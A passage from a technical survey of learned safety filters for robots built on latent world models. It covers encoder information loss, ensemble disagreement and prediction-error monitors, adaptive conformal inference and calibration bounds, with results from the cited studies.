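It also concerns only the present, so the colour camera scores 0.96 in the rice task even though the camera can't show whether the bottle is full. To measure prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues give the model three recorded steps, let it predict the rest of a 16-step sequence, and compare the predicted labels with the true ones. On the rice recordings, the F1 scores were 0.988 without touch and 0.991 with it. The gap that caused so many missed hazards on the robot is barely visible in these scores. It was clear only in the recordings on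 which the two models disagreed, where the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

### Extra sensors in training and stricter thresholds

A robot may have to work without the extra sensor. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that receives only colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared images. With the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

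This is consistent with the claim that no encoder can recover what the sensors missed, because the filter still couldn't tell when to act. The colour images removed no more uncertainty than before (0.15). A violation corresponds to an infrared brightness of 0.75. The filter with both cameras intervened at 0.70 on average (standard deviation 0.07), while the new filter intervened at 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). The new filter had learned to lift the pan, though, probably because lifting it reduces the risk at any temperature. The ordinary colour model hadn't learned this reliably, and in one recording it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a violation.

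For the rice task, Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration to choose a threshold for each model's filter at which it should allow about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. The model without touch needed a much stricter threshold, a failure probability of 0.02 compared with 0.24 for the model with touch. With a full bottle, each filter allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 30 of 50 trials and the filter without touch in 9.

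These numbers closely match the shared-latent argument. A filter that can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one should allow pouring equally often with both, and the filter without touch allowed it in 14% and 18% of trials. Calibration reduced missed hazards but increased false alarms.

Filters that plan for the worst case also can't supply information that the latent state leaves out, but they can respond to its absence more cautiously. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports that robust optimisation in the latent space improved safety even in a deterministic system, where the uncertainty came from partial observability and the model's approximations.

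### Why an encoder discards what the camera shows

An encoder can also drop plainly visible facts if its training doesn't reward keeping them. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to predict the next latent state without reconstructing images. An extra training term keeps the latent states spread out, so the encoder can't make prediction trivial by giving every image the same state.

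They prove that this isn't enough. Suppose one part of a system's state is unstable, like a pole that falls over unless something corrects it, while another part is stable and evolves independently of the first. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its next latent state perfectly, and its latent states can be as spread out as the training requires. It then meets the training objective even though its latent state contains nothing about the pole.

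One remedy is to train the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. For linear systems, there is a proof that if this reconstruction is perfect, the encoder can't have discarded any direction in which the actions can move the state within the chosen number of steps. In a pole-balancing task with camera images, a linear controller failed in all ten trials without this training objective and succeeded in all ten with it. But two planners succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even without it, so the latent state learned without the objective must still have contained useful information about the pole.

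The remedy protects only what actions can change. An obstacle that never moves isn't covered, however dangerous it is to hit.

### Measuring the overlap

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested the world model by Toso and colleagues, including its action-reconstruction objective, with such an obstacle. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal in a simulated U-shaped maze containing a block that stays still during each episode but changes position between episodes. The encoder receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. An action consists of five pushes and counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

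Mootz, Amani and Akhavian wanted to measure how often the latent state forces a filter to treat safe actions like hazards. Recorded latent states and actions are continuous, so no two recordings match exactly. The researchers therefore sorted the recordings into cells of similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe recordings that are in a cell with at least one hazard.

Suppose 100 safe recordings and 10 hazards are divided between two cells. Cell A contains 70 safe recordings and no hazards, and cell B contains 30 safe recordings and all 10 hazards. The overlap is 30%, because 30 of the 100 safe recordings share a cell with hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid all the hazards only by refusing everything in B, including the 30 safe actions.

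The general proof works the same way. To accept no recorded hazard, such a filter must reject every cell that contains one. It then also rejects all the safe recordings in those cells, and their share is the overlap. It can accept every other cell, so it can achieve exactly this minimum.

The overlap is sensitive to single recordings and to cell size. In the example, moving one hazard from B to A would raise the overlap from 30% to 100%. Putting all the data in one cell would also give 100%, and putting each recording in its own cell would give 0%. The overlap is therefore useful mainly for comparing latent states at the same resolution.

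It also isn't a minimum for filters in general. A trained classifier receives the latent state itself, so it can use small differences within a cell to make different decisions, though it still can't separate two situations whose latent states are identical.

### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three designs: a classifier trained on the original world model's latent state, a world model trained jointly with the labels, and a separate encoder trained only for safety. The planner uses the original latent state in all three.

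Each filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of all hazards, so the comparison shows how many safe actions each one refused at a similar miss rate.

| Measure | Classifier on the world model | Labels added to the world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
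| Paired scenes separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The paired scenes provide the most direct evidence. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian created 600 pairs in which the ball, its velocity, the goal and the action are the same, and only the block's position differs. The action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other, so a filter separates the pair if it rejects the action in the first scene and accepts it in the second.

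The filter on the original latent state did not distinguish the safe action from the unsafe one in any of the 600 pairs. It rejected both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116, which produced 484 false alarms and 116 missed hazards. The block was visible in the images, but shifting its position changed the latent state by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The proof by Toso and colleagues probably explains this, since no action can move the block. The block also affects the ball only on contact, so ignoring it probably adds little to the average prediction error.

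The first filter accepted about 2% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those caused by the block. An engineer who checked only the overall miss rate would have missed this weakness.

With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as it did without a filter. But without a filter, 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The other two filters led to fewer wall contacts than the separate encoder, partly because they stopped the ball before it reached most goals.

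Keeping the block in the latent state doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Mootz, Amani and Akhavian gave the same type of classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The exact state contains everything relevant, so the separate encoder must also have put the information into a form that the small classifier could use more easily. The encoder was trained to predict how long the ball would take to brake, which may have helped.

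The separate encoder's ranking didn't depend on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, its overlap was 0.37, compared with 0.84–0.86 for the original latent state and 0.78–0.81 for the one trained with labels. But the study covers one environment and one world model, and the first two designs were each trained only once. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and a latent state of 20 numbers instead of 192, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training it separately.

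### Do safety labels improve the latent state?

In the maze, adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, but in the image comparison by He and colleagues, the agent trained with a violation loss made the most accurate predictions. The unshielded agent's images were worse even though it entered unsafe states more often than the agent with latent shielding, so a lack of experience with those states can't explain the difference. It may be due to the violation loss or to chance.

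He et al. judged the quality of images, while the maze experiment tested whether the latent state contained one particular fact. Their Dreamer agent had to reconstruct the whole image, so its training encouraged the latent state to retain the red squares even without safety labels. The world model in the maze didn't reconstruct images, so its training did less to encourage the latent state to retain the block.

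An experiment on the cart and pole gives stronger evidence that a safety-related loss can help. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian trained 60 encoders to compress the system's four state variables into two numbers. For half of them, they added a loss for failing to recover the cart's position, which determines whether it is still on the track. They then estimated the fibre defect, which measures how much true safety can differ between states that share a latent state. Safety was scored from 1 at the middle of the track to 0 at its ends. The median defect was 0.80 without the extra loss and 0.03 with it, and the two groups' values didn't overlap.

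That task was much easier for the encoder. It received the exact state, and the extra loss used a position in metres, with a weight of 10. In the maze, the encoder had to find the block in an image, and the extra loss used only a yes-or-no label, with a weight of 1. Such a label gives little information about where the block is, especially when most hazards come from walls.

These results suggest that safety labels can improve a latent state if the observations contain the missing fact and the loss is strong enough to make the encoder keep it. Nobody has yet tested this directly by varying the loss's weight in the maze. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues let the classifier's loss change the entire world model, but no weight would have been enough for the filter to time its interventions well, because the colour images didn't reliably show the temperature.

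### Filters built on pre-trained vision models

Instead of training an encoder from scratch, engineers can start with one already trained on a large collection of images. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, found that filters using such encoders could be competitive with those given the exact state of a car and its surroundings. They kept the encoders frozen and tested the filters on recordings of simulated accidents.

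Tabbara, Yang and colleagues extended the comparison in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They built filters on five pre-trained encoders and one trained together with the world model, and tested them in three simulated tasks. They compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones, which the filter's training could also change. Fine-tuning reduced the average number of violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. This suggests that general-purpose image features often don't represent safety in the most useful way.

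Fine-tuning sometimes reduced violations but also lowered the success rate. In the CarGoal task, where a car must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, the success rate fell for five of the six encoders. With the R3M encoder, fine-tuning reduced violations from 73 to 49 per episode, but the success rate fell from 86% to 32%. Without a filter, the car always reached the goal and had 61 violations per episode, so the filter with the frozen R3M encoder did worse than no filter on both measures.

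A better safety classifier didn't guarantee a better filter either. Tabbara and colleagues tested two versions of the DINOv2 encoder on a humanoid robot that had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. One version used the features of every image patch, about 75,000 numbers, and the other used a single short summary vector. With frozen encoders, the correlation between the classifier's output and the true labels was 0.77 using the patch features and 0.45 using the summary vector. Yet the filter had 3.5 violations per episode with the patch features and 1.3 with the summary vector. They suggest that the long patch-feature vector dilutes the relevant information, which makes the safety value harder to learn.

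Fine-tuning the encoder also changes the meaning of the latent state, so methods that check imagined futures can no longer rely on a world model trained with the old encoder. Tabbara and colleagues therefore use the fine-tuned filters to evaluate each action directly from the current latent state, without predicting what follows. Retraining the world model would make prediction possible again, but it takes one or two days per encoder and task.

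Whether predicting ahead is worth that effort depends on the encoder. In the apple task, predicting one step ahead reduced violations from 3.5 to 1.9 per episode with the frozen patch features, but increased them from 1.9 to 8.1 with the frozen R3M encoder. R3M's features were useful for judging the current situation, but the world model predicted them poorly.

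## Detecting model error while the agent acts

A world model can predict well in every test and still be wrong once the agent is acting, for example because the floor is wetter than in any recording or the camera images arrive late. A safety filter can become more cautious if it detects the error in time. Researchers have built filters on three warning signals: disagreement among several networks that predict the same thing, a safety value lower than expected, and a gap between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation.

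### Disagreement among an ensemble

Hansen and Wang compared repeated predictions from a single model. An ensemble instead compares the predictions of several networks that learned from the same data but started from different random parameters. The networks tend to disagree more where they had less data.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe on this pattern. They freeze a trained world model, then train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current latent state $x$ and the action $a$. Each network outputs a normal distribution. A wide distribution means that the outcome is random, while differences between the networks' distributions suggest a lack of data. UNISafe measures only the differences, using the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

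$$u = D(x,a) = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k).$$

Here $f_k$ is the distribution from network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks, and $H$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ but with means a distance $d$ apart, the formula becomes

$$u = -\ln\frac{1 + e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

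The value of $u$ is 0 when the means agree, however large $\sigma$ is, and 0.38 when they are two standard deviations apart. Well-understood randomness in an outcome therefore doesn't raise the alarm.

UNISafe counts a step as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $u_{\max}$. It replaces the classifier's margin $\ell(x)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(x),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and learns the safety value from this new margin. The filter therefore also avoids states from which the agent could no longer stay within familiar territory. When the agent acts, the safety policy takes over if the proposed action has too much disagreement or leads to a state with a low safety value. If even the safety policy's action has too much disagreement, the robot halts.

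The disagreement depends on the action as well as the latent state, because a world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar prediction. In one example, the recordings of a simulated car never showed it entering a purple hazard. When Seo and colleagues had the model imagine steering into the hazard, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked ordinary, and only the step leading to it was strange. In a related test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe detected 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that checked only how common the predicted latent state was.

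Seo and colleagues set $u_{\max}$ by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. This limits how often the filter raises an alarm on data like its training data, but not how often it misses hazards, because the recordings contain no examples of the unfamiliar situations that it should detect. The exact threshold also matters a lot. In the same test, raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

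They then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that must pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
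| UNISafe, using variance instead | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent safety filter but intervened about five times as often. The version in the last row used the variance of the networks' average predictions, which doesn't separate randomness from a lack of data. It failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

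On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. Changing the target block's colour didn't push the disagreement over the threshold, but larger changes to the scene made the robot halt.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

The networks in an ensemble can all learn the same wrong thing, so low disagreement doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be inaccurate even in familiar situations, and that their ensemble, which is separate from the world model, may not reflect that model's true uncertainty. They chose a separate ensemble because it takes less computation and because building the ensemble into the world model gave worse latent states in their tests.

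In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement tracks the error of recurrent state-space models. They trained five models on each of four simulated tasks, such as making a cheetah-like robot run. For each model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, then used the model to predict 50 steps from each. They decoded the robot's body position from every predicted latent state and compared it with the position reached by taking the same actions in the simulator.

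The position error grew whether the model started from familiar or unfamiliar states. The disagreement, however, stayed low throughout when the starting states were familiar, and began high but quickly fell to the same low level when they were unfamiliar. The decoder can't be the cause of the growing error, because the decoded positions stayed accurate when the model started from familiar states and received a new observation at every step.

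Berger and colleagues attribute the false confidence to an attractor effect, in which imagined futures drift towards latent states that were common in training. The networks' predictions agree there, even though the real robot is in a different state. In a comparison model that predicted body positions directly, without images, unfamiliar starting states instead led to unstable predictions with high disagreement. The evidence for the attractor comes mostly from looking at two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues call the effect an observation rather than a definitive finding.

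The imagined futures also overestimated the reward. Safety values might be too optimistic for the same reason, but the experiments had no safety labels.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for five models with a different design. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from the task policy, but only 0.03 when they were random. This is a problem for a safety filter, because warnings matter most when the agent does something unusual. Disagreement ranked the errors better when combined with a score for how close the situation was to the training data.

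These results affect some parts of UNISafe more than others. When the agent acts, UNISafe measures disagreement for a single step from an encoded latent state, and Berger and colleagues consider disagreement informative at that range. Training uses imagined futures of up to 20 or 30 steps, but a single step with disagreement above the threshold makes the whole future count as a failure, even if disagreement falls later. The filter is more vulnerable to errors that build up over many steps when each step looks familiar.

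Repairing predictions could create the same kind of false confidence. *MEND* suggests either moving the suspicious patches of a predicted latent state towards valid ones or saving the prediction to retrain the model later. If a suspicious patch contains a real but unfamiliar hazard, the repair might replace the hazard with something familiar and harmless.

### Checking the safety value against its own target

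The second signal requires no ensemble. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use it in a method called ACoFi. Before an action, the filter has a learned safety value $Q(x_t,a_t)$. After the action, the encoder computes the next latent state $x_{t+1}$ from the new observation, and the filter can calculate what the value should have been:

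$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x_t) + \gamma\min\{\ell(x_t),\ V(x_{t+1})\}.$$

This is the target that trained $Q$ in the first place, except that $x_{t+1}$ now comes from a real observation. The error score is

$$S_t = \max\{Q(x_t,a_t) - R_t,\ 0\},$$

so only overestimates of safety count. Suppose $\gamma = 0.98$, the margin is 1, and the filter gave an action a safety value of 0.9. If the next state has a value of only 0.4, the target is 0.41 and the score is 0.49.

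ACoFi uses past scores to decide how much extra safety to demand. It permits the task policy's action $a$ only if

$$Q(x_t,a) > q_t + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest acceptable safety value and $q_t$ is a quantile of the past scores. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the same margin as before, an action with a value of 0.5 passes if $q_t$ is 0, because the limit is 0.12. It fails if $q_t$ is 0.49, because the limit is then 0.61.

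### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal calibration fixes a threshold in advance and assumes that new data resemble the held-out examples. This assumption fails when the environment changes. Gibbs and Candès proposed a version that keeps adjusting the threshold, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Let $\alpha$ be the share of steps on which the user will tolerate a score above the threshold, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if $S_t > q_t$ and 0 otherwise. After each step, the update is

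$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

and the next threshold $q_{t+1}$ is the $(1-\alpha_{t+1})$ quantile of the scores so far. The constant $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment.

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a score above the threshold lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the next threshold stricter. A score below it raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. The two changes balance when one score in five exceeds the threshold, which is the intended rate. Starting from 0.2, five scores in a row above the threshold bring $\alpha_t$ to zero. The threshold then becomes infinite, and ACoFi switches to the safety policy.

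Whatever the data, the share of high scores over $T$ steps stays close to the target:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

With the same settings, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so the share must be between 18.3% and 21.7% after 1,000 steps but can be anywhere from 3% to 37% after 100. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The high scores could therefore all come just before a crash.

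Huriot and colleagues use this result to show that, in the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a safety value below $\varepsilon$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all steps. They also apply this limit to the task policy's own steps, which doesn't follow. If the task policy acts on half of the steps, up to 40% of its own steps could lead to a value below $\varepsilon$ without exceeding a limit of 20% of all steps. The guarantee concerns the learned safety value, not actual collisions.

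The experiments have the same limitation, because they count steps with a low learned value as violations. For a simulated car with random disturbances to its speed, steering or both, there were 1.7 to 2.4 of these steps per run with ACoFi, compared with 3.4 to 4.8 with a fixed threshold. In the CarGoal task, ACoFi with $\alpha = 0.2$ reduced them from 140 to 36 per 1,000 steps. But the car reached only 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one.

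These counts wouldn't include a hazard that the learned value misses. ACoFi's error score might not reflect it either, because $Q$ and $R_t$ come from the same learned function. If that function learned from a wrong world model, both can be wrong and still match.

### Comparing predictions with the next observation

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. At each step, the model predicts a latent state $\hat x_t$, and the encoder then computes $x_t$ with the help of the new observation. The distance between them,

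$$e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat x_t \rVert_2,$$

is the prediction error. Their filter uses adaptive conformal inference on these errors to choose a radius $r_{t+1}$ around the next predicted state, and then takes the lowest safety value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat x_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert x - \hat x_{t+1}\rVert_2 \,\leq\, r_{t+1}} V(x), \qquad r_{t+1} = \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max}).$$

The search for the lowest value uses gradient descent. The filter then replaces the ordinary safety value with $\bar V$. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a threshold of 0.15, the action passes at a radius of 1, where the lowest value is 0.3, but not at a radius of 2, where it is 0.1.

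The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search from reaching latent vectors that correspond to no real situation. Cao and Bansal calculate it from held-out recordings. For each recording, they find the error level that only a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the steps exceed. They set $q_{\max}$ so that this level for a new recording stays below it with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. The filter starts with the radius at its cap, so it is most cautious before it has observed any errors.

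Their coverage theorem combines the two calibrations. For a new run that is exchangeable with the held-out recordings, meaning that their order carries no information,

$$P\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[e_t > r_t] \leq \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}\right) \geq 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}.$$

The sum counts the steps on which the encoded latent state falls outside the radius. In the simulated arm experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.2, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.1 and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ was 0.05. With these settings, the fraction of such steps is at most $0.3 + 17/T$ with a probability of at least 95%. The settings for the real robot were looser, and for a ten-second run of 150 steps the theorem limits the fraction to 56% with a probability of at least 75%.

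The theorem covers only the size of the prediction errors. A latent state can lie within the radius and still have a wrong safety value, and a violation can happen at a step where the error exceeds the radius. The theorem is also no longer justified when the environment changes. Adaptive conformal inference alone works for any data, but the cap, $q_{\max}$, relies on recordings from the old environment. If every error exceeds $q_{\max}$, the radius can't grow enough to cover them. Cao and Bansal add that the filter's recovery actions can break the theorem's assumption if the recordings don't include them.

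### Testing the three signals on the same tasks

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and the ordinary latent safety filter. In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery region that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in any training recording. In the run they describe, the car entered the region at step 10. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, so its threshold didn't adjust and the car crashed. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away from the obstacle.

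The ensemble probably failed because the car's positions, headings and steering commands all resembled the training data, and every network had learned the normal speed. Cao and Bansal mapped the networks' disagreement across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the slippery region.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm must place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. Cao and Bansal then created larger errors by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying the camera images. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary filter.

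UNISafe had the fewest failures under the same changes but often didn't finish the task. The networks' disagreement crossed the threshold so often that the safety policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that the complicated contacts and larger range of actions made the networks disagree more often than they had for the car. Their own filter also left more attempts unfinished under the changes, because the task policy had never learned to continue from the positions where the safety policy left the arm. The choice between the filters depends on how much worse it is to break a vase than to leave the task unfinished.

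The third test used a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for 480 runs. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the robot suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but ACoFi and the ordinary filter prevented few. When the camera images were delayed by ten steps (about two thirds of a second), Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

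The delayed images favour Cao and Bansal's method to some extent, because they make the observations inconsistent with the robot's actions, which is close to what the prediction error measures. The replays are also more favourable to UNISafe than the simulated arm is, because the recorded actions continue regardless of what the filter does, so the robot can't stall in the same way. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, still fast enough for 15 decisions a second.

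### Uncertainty and prediction error as failure detectors

Prediction error isn't always a better signal than a world model's own uncertainty. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot remotely, and the typical failure was a dropped cable. The world model learned only from recordings of successful attempts. It predicts a distribution for each number in the next latent state, and the uncertainty score is the average standard deviation of those distributions.

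Ward and colleagues calibrated a threshold for each score on seven successful recordings and tested it on seven successes and nine failures. They repeated this with 32 different splits of the successful recordings.

| Score | Successes recognised | Failures detected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

The four-point difference is less than one recording in 16, so it could easily be chance. Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is more reliable because a prediction can match the next observation by luck even when the situation is unfamiliar.

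The type of failure may matter as well. Before dropping a cable, the robot often moved in ways absent from the successful recordings, so the model's input was already unusual. On the slippery floor, the input was familiar and only the result had changed. Uncertainty can warn of an unusual action before it happens, while prediction error can reveal a change that no model trained on the old data would predict.

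When Ward and colleagues reduced the friction in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the uncertainty score generally rose. Their model receives past states and actions, so the block's altered motion may have shown up in its input. They warn that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, could also trigger the alarm.

The cable test measures whether the monitor detects a failure at any point in a recording. The monitor flags a recording if the highest smoothed score exceeds the threshold, so an alarm after the cable has fallen still counts as correct. In one example, the uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable, but it had also risen during three aborted attempts to grab a cable, which weren't failures. To prevent a drop, a safety filter would have to distinguish an impending failure from an aborted grab in time and have a safe action available.

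### Errors that show only after the action

Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it provides no formal safety guarantee. A reaction can come too late, as it does for the car with worn brakes whose world model assumes good ones. As long as the car keeps its speed, every prediction is correct and the radius stays small. The first step of braking reveals the error, but by then the car has too little room to stop, and the safety policy is already braking as hard as it can.

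Prediction error tests the model only on actions the agent has taken, which may not include the ones it needs in an emergency. If a car's brakes are faulty, for example, prediction error can't reveal the fault until the car brakes. A light tap on the brakes early on would reveal it while there is still room to stop. An ensemble can evaluate braking in advance, but if all its networks learned from a car with good brakes, they will agree on the wrong stopping distance.

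Prediction error is also measured against the encoded latent state, so it can't reveal a hazard that the encoder leaves out, as with the simulated cart that ran off its track.

A large gap doesn't always mean danger. In one of the tomato runs, the error spiked when the tomato bounced unpredictably as the arm grasped the dustpan. The distance $e_t$ weights every number in the latent state equally, whether or not safety depends on it. An error in predicting something harmless therefore widens the radius in every direction, including those in which the safety value falls.

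## What can be guaranteed about a learned safety check

Monitoring can catch some errors while the agent acts, but an engineer can't learn from it how often the filter will still accept a dangerous action. Some methods put a limit on that rate, or on how far the system can move towards a violation.

Such a limit may apply only to the learned model. Proving that a car never goes over a cliff in any imagined future doesn't protect a real car whose brakes are worse than those in the model. A guarantee about the real world also requires either a limit on the model's error or tests of the filter on real outcomes.

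A limit on missed hazards may also hold only on average. A filter that misses 2% of all hazards may miss none of one kind and 15% of another. Classical shielding, by contrast, guarantees that no run contains a violation if the environment conforms to the abstraction.

### Calibrating a filter on held-out hazards

Conformal calibration gives an average guarantee about real outcomes. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used it for their filters in the maze with the movable block. A classifier scores each proposed action, and more dangerous actions should score higher. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold $\tau$.

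To set the threshold, they ran 600 new episodes of random actions, and 598 of these contained a usable hazard. They took one hazard from each, since hazards from the same episode tend to be alike. With $n$ hazards and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor = \lfloor 0.02 \times 599 \rfloor = \lfloor 11.98 \rfloor = 11.$$

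The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is below the 11th smallest of the 598. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts it only if it takes one of the lowest 11 places, so the probability of accepting a hazard is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. On separate test episodes, the three filters accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of hazards, which is consistent with the bound given the size of the test.

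Because $k$ must be at least 1, a miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 recorded hazards, and a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. Collecting that many is easy in a simulated maze but hard for a robot whose hazards are real collisions.

### Why the bound holds for a poor classifier

The argument depends only on the ranking of the hazards' scores, so it holds even if the classifier is bad. Suppose a classifier outputs a random number between 0 and 1 for every action. The 11th smallest of 598 such numbers is about 0.018, so the filter accepts about 2% of hazards, as guaranteed. But it also accepts only about 2% of safe actions, so the agent can hardly move.

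A poor classifier therefore has to refuse safe actions to meet the bound. The table shows the share of safe actions refused at different permitted miss rates. The first classifier receives only the ball's position and velocity, so it can't detect the block.

| Input to the classifier | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity | 84.0% | 69.2% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| World model's latent state | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 4.1% |
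| Latent state of a separate safety encoder | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 4.4% |

The classifiers had learned from labels that omitted contacts during the pushes. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian corrected this error before evaluating the filters. Mistakes in the training labels can make a filter refuse more safe actions, but the bound still holds as long as the calibration labels are right.

Errors in the world model can't invalidate the bound either, because the calibration labels record what happened in the simulator after each action, not what the world model predicted. The bound therefore applies to the environment itself, provided that its assumptions hold there.

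### What the average leaves out

The 2% is an average over calibration sets as well as over hazards. An engineer has only one calibration set, which may by chance give a threshold that is too lenient. With 598 hazards and no tied scores, there is a 35% chance that the filter's actual miss rate is above 2%, and about a 3% chance that it is above 3%.

The average also covers all kinds of hazard together, so a filter can meet the bound and still miss many of the hazards the block causes. Engineers could calibrate the filter separately for each kind, but they would need to know the kinds in advance and have enough examples of each.

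Finally, the bound applies to one action at a time, so the risk adds up over an episode. An engineer could keep the total risk over 60 actions below 2% by dividing the permitted rate by 60, but calibration would then need at least 2,999 hazards.

### When the premises fail

The ranking argument holds only if the new hazard is exchangeable with the calibration hazards. This is doubtful for a planner, because Mootz, Amani and Akhavian calibrated on random actions. Each random action in their data has five pushes that can differ, while the planner holds one push for all five steps. A held push can total as much as 5 along each axis, but five independent random pushes partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only about 1.3. The planner can therefore propose fast movements that are rare in the calibration data.

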